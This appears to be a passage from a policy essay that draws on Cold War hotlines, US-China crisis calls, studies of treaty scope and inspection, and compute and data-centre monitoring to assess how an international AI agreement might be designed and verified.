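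On 6 June Johnson suggested that both countries support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and the hotline could not help him coordinate with his own diplomats in that time. His delegate in New York had meanwhile agreed to a ceasefire with no withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's Arab allies. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the version with a withdrawal, but Johnson's advisers were delighted with the delegate's version and held the Soviets to it.

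Two days later Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy ordered the carrier *Saratoga* to send eight aircraft there (Jewish Virtual Library, *The USS Liberty Incident*). Soviet forces were watching the American fleet and might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what the planes were for, and Kosygin told the Egyptian president. The next day Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that this was "the purpose for which it was invented" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*). Thompson agreed, and said the message had made a big impression on the Russians. The message would have been useful even if Kosygin had not replied, because he needed only the information.

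The most dangerous exchange came on the morning of 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing in Syria. Kosygin wrote that if they did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps "including military", which might lead to a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

The line worked quickly, according to notations on the messages listed in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Moscow sent the threat at 8:48, and Johnson had it in English at 9:05. His reply left at 9:39. By 11:59 the two sides had exchanged six messages, and each Soviet message had reached Johnson in translation within 21 minutes.

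Johnson sent a calm answer, although some of his advisers worried that a polite one would look like backing down. He also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. In Saunders's note, *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms recalled pointing out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson therefore had two ways of reaching Kosygin that morning, and he used the ships to warn him.

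The hotline probably helped prevent a misreading of the *Liberty* flights. Its effect on 10 June is harder to judge. Miller thinks it briefly made the crisis worse by giving Kosygin a quick way to threaten. The tension then eased partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. No one used the line in the weeks before the war, when a message might have done more.

### Later uses, and a list of triggers

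Miller and other writers have pieced together a few later uses. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he sent a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. The superpowers used the line again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Jimmy Carter said the message he sent after the invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest of his presidency. Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election by hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. In at least three of these cases, a president or his aides used the line to apply pressure, which its designers did not intend.

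Neither government has published a full list of the line's uses, as the Arms Control Association notes. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the line "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, and he may have known of cases that remain secret. But the known cases come from declassified files and from the memoirs of people who wanted to look good. The peace after 1963 does not prove that the line helped, because the superpowers had also avoided war before then, and two governments willing to build such a line may be more willing to settle a crisis even without it.

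The American paper of December 1962 had argued against trying to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. In 1971 the two governments agreed on a partial list. It came out of the talks on limiting strategic weapons, where one working group dealt with nuclear accidents and another with improving the hotline. Under the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side must:

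- notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems;
- give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

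They promised to use mainly the hotline for urgent messages of this kind. The first two duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so a government has to judge how serious its own accident is before it has to report it. The third leaves much less room for argument, because it depends only on whether a planned missile flight crosses the border in that direction.

### Calls to Beijing

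After a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, the United States and China began to negotiate a direct line between their presidents, which they announced in April 1998. American officials proposed a telephone link between the two defence ministries in the early 2000s, but the two sides did not agree on it until February 2008. They added video in 2015. This history and the cases below come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an article by two American specialists on China.

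| Date | What had happened | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Bill Clinton called Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
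| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The Americans radioed the vessel to ask for it back | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley called his counterpart on the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
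| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Austin called on the defence link | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused the call |

Some of these cases did not test a hotline. In 2001 the defence link did not exist and the ambassador was phoning the ministry, and in 2016 nobody seems to have tried the link. This is not reassuring, because it means Chinese officials went quiet on ordinary channels as well. They also tended to suspend routine military contacts in a crisis and negotiate new ones afterwards.

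The 2020 call is the clearest success. Milley assured his counterpart that Donald Trump would not start a conflict with China to help himself in the election. Unofficial meetings, of the kind that bring together retired officers and scholars from both countries, had helped alert him to Beijing's worry, so the call was useful for answering a concern that had already reached Washington.

Whether a side answers also depends on whether it needs information. In 2020 the Chinese thought they might soon be attacked and wanted to hear that they would not be. After the balloon incident they had little to learn from Austin. The Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

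Most known uses of the Moscow line concerned wars that other countries had started. Johnson and Kosygin could discuss what Israel and Syria were doing without having to justify what their own forces were doing, apart from the fleet. Washington has usually called Beijing about something one had just done to the other. Ruhl's example of a runaway AI system from a third country therefore looks like an easier subject for an AI hotline than his example of a stray American drone in the South China Sea.

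### Seatbelts for speeders

Many American experts think that Beijing objects to crisis lines on principle. On this view, a crisis line is like a seatbelt that makes a speeding driver feel safe enough to keep speeding. A line for handling collisions between American spy planes and Chinese fighters would make the United States more comfortable sending the planes. It would also imply that the flights are a normal activity for the two militaries to manage, when China wants them to stop.

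The American case for the lines is based on what can happen without them. In 1950 China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington did not ask Beijing how serious the warning was. American forces crossed, and China entered the war. Freeman and McFarland contrast this with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments used dozens of times during the Cold War.

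This does not really answer the objection, since a line could prevent some wars and still encourage risky flights. A better reply is that the United States was already flying close to China in 2001, seven years before the defence link, and has kept flying although it cannot count on China to answer. The line probably has little effect on how many planes it sends. But China may still gain from not answering. If Redden and Saunders are right that Beijing harasses American planes to make surveillance feel dangerous, a reliable way to calm things down would reduce that danger.

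The objection also explains some of the unanswered calls poorly. The balloon was Chinese, so in that case the side taking the risk was also the one refusing to talk. Jiang's refusal in 1999 followed an American mistake that had nothing to do with patrols. Freeman and McFarland offer several other reasons. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick call might waste those chances. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot safely be as open as the United States. Chinese leaders would also rather discuss what they see as the root of the trouble, which is American policy towards their political system and core interests.

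The way the Chinese government works may explain as much as any of these. Junior officials who talk to foreigners in a crisis risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. A call from an American defence secretary also reportedly does not go straight to his counterpart. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Mishra (2024), in *China*, an interview on crisis communications, that messages on the defence lines go first to a telecommunications office at the leadership compound in Beijing, which decides which military body should have them.

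Any of these obstacles could affect the AI incident channel. China might revive the seatbelt objection if it believed that a warning line made it easier for American companies to take risks with their models.

### What a line needs besides wires

Someone at each end must have the authority to say something. The Soviets understood this in 1967, when they wanted Johnson at the hotline machine. On the lines to Beijing, no one below the top leadership has that authority, and appointing a duty officer would not help if he had to wait days before speaking. Ruhl proposes a text line on which an official can confirm that a message has arrived without replying to it. This would require little of the official, and the caller would at least know that someone had the message. Senior American officials leave with each administration, so Freeman and McFarland suggest a permanent, nonpartisan coordinator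 attached to the National Security Council.

Zhao mentions one line that already works at a lower level. When two satellites are about to collide, an American military centre can warn its Chinese counterpart directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. This may be easier because the warning is technical, both countries could lose a satellite, and both sides know what the call is about before they answer it.

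American officials believed that an incident like the balloon was what the 2008 link was for, and Beijing evidently did not. A written list of triggers agreed in advance, like the one from 1971, might not have made Wei pick up, but it would have made his refusal a breach of an agreement and harder to blame on the atmosphere between the two countries. At least some triggers for AI should work like the rule on missile launches and not depend on a government's judgment, because a government embarrassed by an accident will be slow to decide that it was serious enough to report.

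There is less evidence that practice helps. Four years of New Year's greetings had shown that the Moscow line worked, but the Americans still did not know how to address a Soviet premier or where to put the terminal. The American paper of 1962 said that using the line for other business would not make it less effective, and more such use might have revealed both problems before they came up in a war.

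A government can also cut off regular contact. Beijing and Taipei opened a hotline in 2015, and Beijing suspended it the next year, after Taiwan elected a president who was less keen on unification. Freeman and McFarland therefore recommend quiet meetings between designated officials, modeled on the talks that Eisenhower's government began with China in the 1950s. Those talks were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, but the two governments kept them going until Kissinger went to Beijing in 1971, including through years when Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons, by some counts eight times.

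## What comparisons across many agreements show about scope and membership

Writers on AI cite the four accords because they succeeded. A study of only those four could not show whether narrow scope had helped, because it would leave out the narrow proposals that failed.

Even a full list of signed agreements would leave out attempts that never produced one. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample from the United Nations' treaty collection instead of picking cases by hand, but that collection contains only agreements that governments concluded.

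Most studies that compare many agreements look at how many states join and how much they promise, and seldom measure scope. In these studies a "broad" agreement is one with many members, so the findings bear only indirectly on accords with a narrow scope.

### Good compliance may mean easy promises

In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly keep their treaties even without the threat of punishment. The scholars concluded that governments should treat violations as management problems and respond with clearer rules, technical help and more openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but disagreed that it supported this approach to violations.

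Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty's compliance record in light of its depth, because states choose what to attempt and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. They illustrate the problem with a school board member who hears few mistakes from an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals do not matter, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

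A model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. A country that cheats gains until the other raises its own tariffs. With the payoffs assumed in the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if this punishment lasts two periods. Even the threat of a permanent return to full tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

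American arms agreements roughly fit this pattern. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze missile launchers near their existing numbers, and its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. The naval treaties between the world wars restricted arms much more tightly, and states broke them more often. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

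Downs and colleagues admit that some deep agreements have held with little enforcement. Their examples are the treaties from around the end of the Cold War that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and reduced conventional forces and strategic weapons. The Soviet system was changing so fast by then that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

A perfect compliance record would therefore be weak evidence that an AI agreement was working. The US and Soviet navies sometimes broke the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but it probably changed more behaviour than the ban on orbital weapons, which has no known violations.

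### More members or heavier duties

Downs and colleagues suggested that a small group of committed states might accept stricter obligations than a large group, and enforce them better. States negotiating an AI agreement might then have to choose between strict rules for a few countries and loose rules for many.

Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that states must choose between broad membership and deep commitments only when every member has to accept the same rule. If states vote on a single pollution limit, each reluctant member loosens it for everyone. If each state has its own limit, a reluctant state can promise a small cut without weakening the limits on the others.

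In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins and cuts its pollution by only a third, the total falls to about 2.2, because three of the other four accept much deeper cuts in return.

The fifth state would still be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Gilligan sets this problem aside by assuming that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not rely on that assumption, since a country outside the agreement would also be safer if the members were careful.

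Giving members different duties also suits some AI rules better than others. Countries with large data centres could accept inspections that the rest do not need. But a ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens would achieve little if one member were allowed to release a few.

The largest test of these ideas comes from environmental treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global treaties by 2006. Among treaties of similar subject and age, those with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications, but provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties that promised help to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as similar treaties that offered none.

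This finding offers limited encouragement for AI inspections, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had a monitoring provision, and they concede that many such provisions may be too weak to deter countries from joining. Environmental monitors also rarely need to enter weapons factories. The result on aid is more useful, because it suggests that a reluctant country may join if others lower its costs. Bernauer and colleagues also cite research by Koremenos and others showing that more countries ratify treaties with escape clauses, which is a reason to include withdrawal terms like those in the test ban.

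Studies of trade provide more evidence that large membership has drawbacks. Bearce and Eldredge report in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that as the world trade system gained members, it did less to increase trade between them. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups have trouble agreeing on deep commitments in a first treaty because their members want different things, but they expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. If military rivals behave like trading partners, this would favour starting an AI agreement with a few countries.

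### Three states with different limits

The importance of membership depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose three states would accept duties up to a depth of 2, 5 and 9, and a treaty imposes the same duty on all its members. In the table, a treaty's value is its depth times its number of members.

| Depth of the treaty | States that join | Value if each state's restraint helps separately | Value if the harm occurs unless all three join |
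|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

If each state's restraint helps regardless of what the others do, the best treaty has a depth of 5 and leaves out the most reluctant state. If preventing the harm requires all three states to join, only the treaty with a depth of 2 can help, and only if such a light duty is enough.

Letting each state accept as much as it is willing to would raise the total in the separate case to 16 (2 + 5 + 9). It would not help in the other case if the disaster could start in the state that promised only 2, but aid might. If the other two states could use aid to raise that state's limit from 2 to 4, all three could join a treaty with a depth of 4, worth 12.

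Each state could reduce fallout separately, so the test ban helped even without France and China. Many AI catastrophes would be closer to the case in which all must join, because one engineered pathogen or one system beyond human control could harm everyone. Here "all" means every country where someone could build such a pathogen or system. That is still far fewer than all the world's countries, but the number grows as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

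Even so, a treaty that leaves out a state can be worth having, because that state may not cause a catastrophe. If each of three states independently has a 10 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A treaty that made two of the states completely safe would reduce it to 10 percent. If each state's chance were 90 percent, the same treaty would reduce the total only from 99.9 to 90 percent.

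This helps explain why MIRI insists on stopping everyone, while people who think each AI project is less dangerous may see more value in a deal between the United States and China alone. A crisis line between the two countries would also be useful without other members.

### When inspectors see too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rival states refuse arms control because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an attacker. Fear of cheating alone would not explain the refusal, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

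In their model, one state could build a new weapon in secret while its rival watches. The rival offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving aside that future gains are worth less than present ones, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the first state could lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is what it gives up to make the attempt.

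A rival has to watch a state more closely if that state could arm quickly. With the invented values S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the effort's chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs about an 88 percent chance of detecting it.

The rival may be able to monitor the first state closely enough with its own satellites and spies. If it can't, the first state has to open itself to inspection, which improves detection but may also reveal its weak points. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that level gives a 50 percent chance of detection, inspections can support a deal in the slower case above but not in the faster one.

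Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and aircraft would have required, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

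Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them at home. It later proposed intrusive inspections of only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

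The evidence has weak points. Coe and Vaynman show that admirals in the 1920s and 1930s believed they could detect any important cheating on the naval treaties. But Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. States may therefore sign agreements because they overestimate their ability to detect cheating, which would be a poor basis for an AI agreement.

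Fear of spying can also be an excuse. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The model also explains the form of the 1963 test ban better than it explains why the deal came that year. It predicts a deal wherever states can check compliance from outside, yet Khrushchev refused nearly the same treaty in 1962. To explain timing, Vaynman has since argued that rivals become more willing to take a chance on an agreement when political upheaval makes the other side harder to predict. But she expects suspicious rivals to demand extensive monitoring then. This expectation fits the 1987 missile treaty much better than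 the test ban, which had no inspectors.

Still, the model best explains why narrow scope might help. Leaving a subject out makes agreement easier if verifying compliance on that subject would expose other secrets. Dropping privacy or copyright from an AI treaty would avoid some disputes, but it would not make inspections of data centres any safer for their owners.

AI looks more like interwar aircraft than battleships because the same equipment has civilian and military uses and often sits beside valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made compliance easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though this would have badly hurt their economies. MIRI's plan to supervise every sizeable cluster of AI chips is a milder version of the same idea.

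A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA infiltrated the international inspection teams in Iraq.

### Narrow efforts that failed

None of these studies reports a success rate for narrow proposals, but failures are easy to find. Several of the failed proposals lacked a verification method acceptable to both superpowers. Moscow rejected Eisenhower's 1955 offer to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air, calling it spying. In 1957 it rejected a proposal to halt production of nuclear explosive material under inspection. Yet two years later it accepted inspections in Antarctica, which, as Coe and Vaynman note, did not threaten its other military secrets. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers also failed, but the two sides reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites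 had made missile silos easier to count.

In the anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what counted as a weapon. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The two countries also started from unequal positions, since the Soviet Union had already tested an interceptor while the United States was still developing a new one. Three rounds produced no treaty, and the talks did not resume after the invasion of Afghanistan. The yearly naval reviews continued, which suggests that an arrangement already in operation can survive a crisis more easily than an unfinished negotiation.

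The proposed worldwide ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons is harder for the model to explain. Coe and Vaynman cite such a ban as fairly easy to inspect, because the plants are few, large and slow. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty in 1993, but the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has never negotiated one. The conference works by consensus, so any member can block talks. Pakistan has done so because a halt to new production would preserve what it sees as India's lead in existing stocks. A freeze on AI capabilities would also lock in a lead, giving whichever country was behind a similar grievance.

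In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches. The centre would not have limited any weapon, and officers from the two countries had already worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the date change caused false alarms. But officials could not settle questions of tax and legal liability before relations worsened, and the Moscow centre never opened. The 1963 hotline, by contrast, was working ten weeks after the agreement was signed. A first test message on the AI incident channel would be better evidence of progress than the announcement was.

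## Physical boundaries, and whether AI has any

Between 1959 and 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear tests or nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, the atmosphere, the oceans, orbit and the seabed. In those years they accepted almost no limits on what they built or stored at home. An AI agreement of the same kind would need the dangerous activity to happen somewhere outsiders can watch. Large data centres are the most likely candidate, but they are on home territory, which the early accords left largely unrestricted.

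### Rules drawn on a map

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapon tests and nuclear explosions south of 60 degrees south. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states from fixing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Both are domain limits, like the 1963 and 1967 treaties.

Such rules suit governments that distrust each other. Negotiators can define a boundary by a latitude or a distance from the shore. Ships, aircraft and satellites can watch the sea, the air and orbit without entering anyone's territory, while laboratories and missile bases at home stay closed. A state that breaks the rule also cannot defend itself by claiming a peaceful purpose, because the rule applies regardless of purpose. Antarctica is a partial exception, since armed forces may work there in support of science.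 Whether a military aircraft is allowed on the ice depends on what it is for, so the treaty lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time.

Simple rules also hold better under stress. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, complete bans have generally fared better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing cities and attacked only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A ban on fixing missiles to the seabed is much harder to break by accident than a rule about which targets a bomber may hit.

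A place is also easier to give up if nobody has much there. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, the legal scholars Firmage and Henry (1975) complained that governments had secured peace for outer space, the ocean floor and Antarctica while leaving the great powers' own arms race almost free of law. They saw little evidence that anyone had meant to put weapons on the seabed. The complaint applies less to the test ban, because its first parties had all been testing in the atmosphere.

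Even these physical boundaries are not exact. Underground tests leaked debris across borders, the Soviet Union built a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing one, and submarines carrying nuclear missiles still pass over the seabed. But the basic boundaries have lasted, partly because crossing one would require a state to do something large in a place it did not control.

### When a weapon looks like something else

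Spacecraft changed between 1967 and 1978, when talks on anti-satellite weapons began, although space itself did not. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this is why the talks failed. They rate technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely states must look to catch cheating. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

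| | Few uses, kept apart from other things | Many uses, spread through the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships: agreements that states checked from outside |
| Military use hard to tell | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970: no agreements |

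Nuclear material shows why the second scale matters. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so only an inspector inside can tell which one it is making. Many states accepted inspectors because they would learn little from a nuclear plant about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage, but the only secrets they feared losing were about nuclear technology.

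In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same rockets and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed two years later. By 1971 analysts could tell the two apart, because missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Coe had earlier credited better satellites for the agreements that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the rockets themselves. The two explanations are compatible, since analysts had to see the rockets before they could tell them apart.

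The study covers 24 technologies in 29 periods and counts 23 of the periods as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The result is impressive, but the scholars who proposed the theory also rated the cases and chose the dates at which a technology moved from one category to another, and they could see how negotiations had turned out. The intelligence reports make the missile case convincing, while some of the other cases depend more on judgement.

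AI does badly on both scales. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI from outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect armed forces and companies to use AI for so many things that governments will refuse to show it to inspectors. They conclude that controls on it face "insurmountable challenges".

That conclusion is too strong for a catastrophe-only agreement, which need not separate military from civilian uses. The test ban avoided having to make that distinction by forbidding peaceful nuclear explosions too. A limit on the size of training runs could likewise apply to an army, a drug company and a university, though it would burden the civilian users. Verification would then depend on whether an outsider can tell a forbidden run from a permitted one. The theory's other half still applies in full, because inspecting a data centre could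 expose trade secrets and other people's data as well as the model.

The study's list also excludes parts such as microprocessors, which are not weapons by themselves, so Vaynman and Volpe did not test the theory on chips. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would score badly, and note that no international agreement limits them and that states had little to gain from limiting them. AI may have given states more to gain from limiting chips.

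### Training compute: a clear number that nobody can see

A compute threshold is as easy to write down as a latitude. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, would have governments oversee training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. A run's total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each one does per second, times the length of the run in seconds. None of these figures is visible in the finished model, and all of them usually come from the owner's records.

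Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They would pass the lower threshold in seven hours.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large a site has to be before others can find it. The table lists its findings alongside the time each site would need to reach MIRI's upper limit.

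| Chips of the H100 class | Electric power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large halls and cooling equipment | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

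Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for several thousand homes. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure comes from this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

If the figure is roughly right, a developer could break MIRI's limit in a month at a site one-tenth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably find. A hidden site with just under 10,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 35 times the limit. Outside monitoring cannot enforce a limit this low, so the draft depends on finding and guarding the chips.

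A higher threshold would be easier to monitor. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, and a site with that many chips is hard to hide. But this threshold would also allow runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's draft does. MIRI chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is already above MIRI's threshold.

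As algorithms improve, dangerous training runs will fall below any compute limit negotiators choose. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 1,000 chips 29 days would need 333 chips for the same period next year and 12 in four years, fewer than the 16 chips the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. The run would then total 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely enough to need oversight.

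The same arithmetic weakens the higher thresholds. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellites would start to miss the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of checking methods, estimates that chips' computing per watt also grows about 1.6 times a year, which would shorten that time to about 18 months.

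Negotiators could lower the computation limit every year, but they would have to guess how far algorithms had advanced, and progress is uneven. According to estimates in MIRI's draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress in one step. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent such jumps, but research has no physical boundary to inspect, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills.

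A developer could also split a run into pieces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to moving money in sums too small for a bank to report. By renting from several cloud companies, the developer could keep each piece below the threshold at which a company must notify the authorities. A rule that counted the pieces together would work only if someone noticed that they belonged to the same run.

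### Data centres: visible buildings, invisible work

Large data centres are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for: a very large, flat-roofed hall, rows of backup generators, cooling units with big circular fans, and an electrical substation. A hall of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The study also found that construction at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee did not always match what the companies had announced, so satellite images can reveal errors in a declaration.

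Public tracking has improved quickly. By November 2025, the research group Epoch AI had located about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44 percent, at 86 sites (*AI data centers*). Only three of those sites are in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, attributes the low Chinese count to the limits of open sources.

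Outsiders can partly observe data centres even in a closed country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 MW for its computers and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The estimate relies on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so a hidden site using them would need more cooling and be somewhat easier to find.

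Outsiders learn much less from such a picture than they did from an atmospheric test. Debris in the air showed that someone had exploded a bomb, and the explosion was itself the violation. A data centre is legal, and it looks the same from above whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors can use the picture to locate the building, but to find out what the chips are doing, they have to get inside or have equipment there.

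The number of sites to visit would be manageable if only large ones mattered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records would not neatly separate AI sites from the rest, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. Utilities hold these records inside the country under suspicion, so foreign inspectors would need its cooperation to see them.

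A government could hide the chips in an existing factory or underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an underground data centre may look like any other tunnelling project. The government could also generate its own power. Some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out that a state that works at it could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

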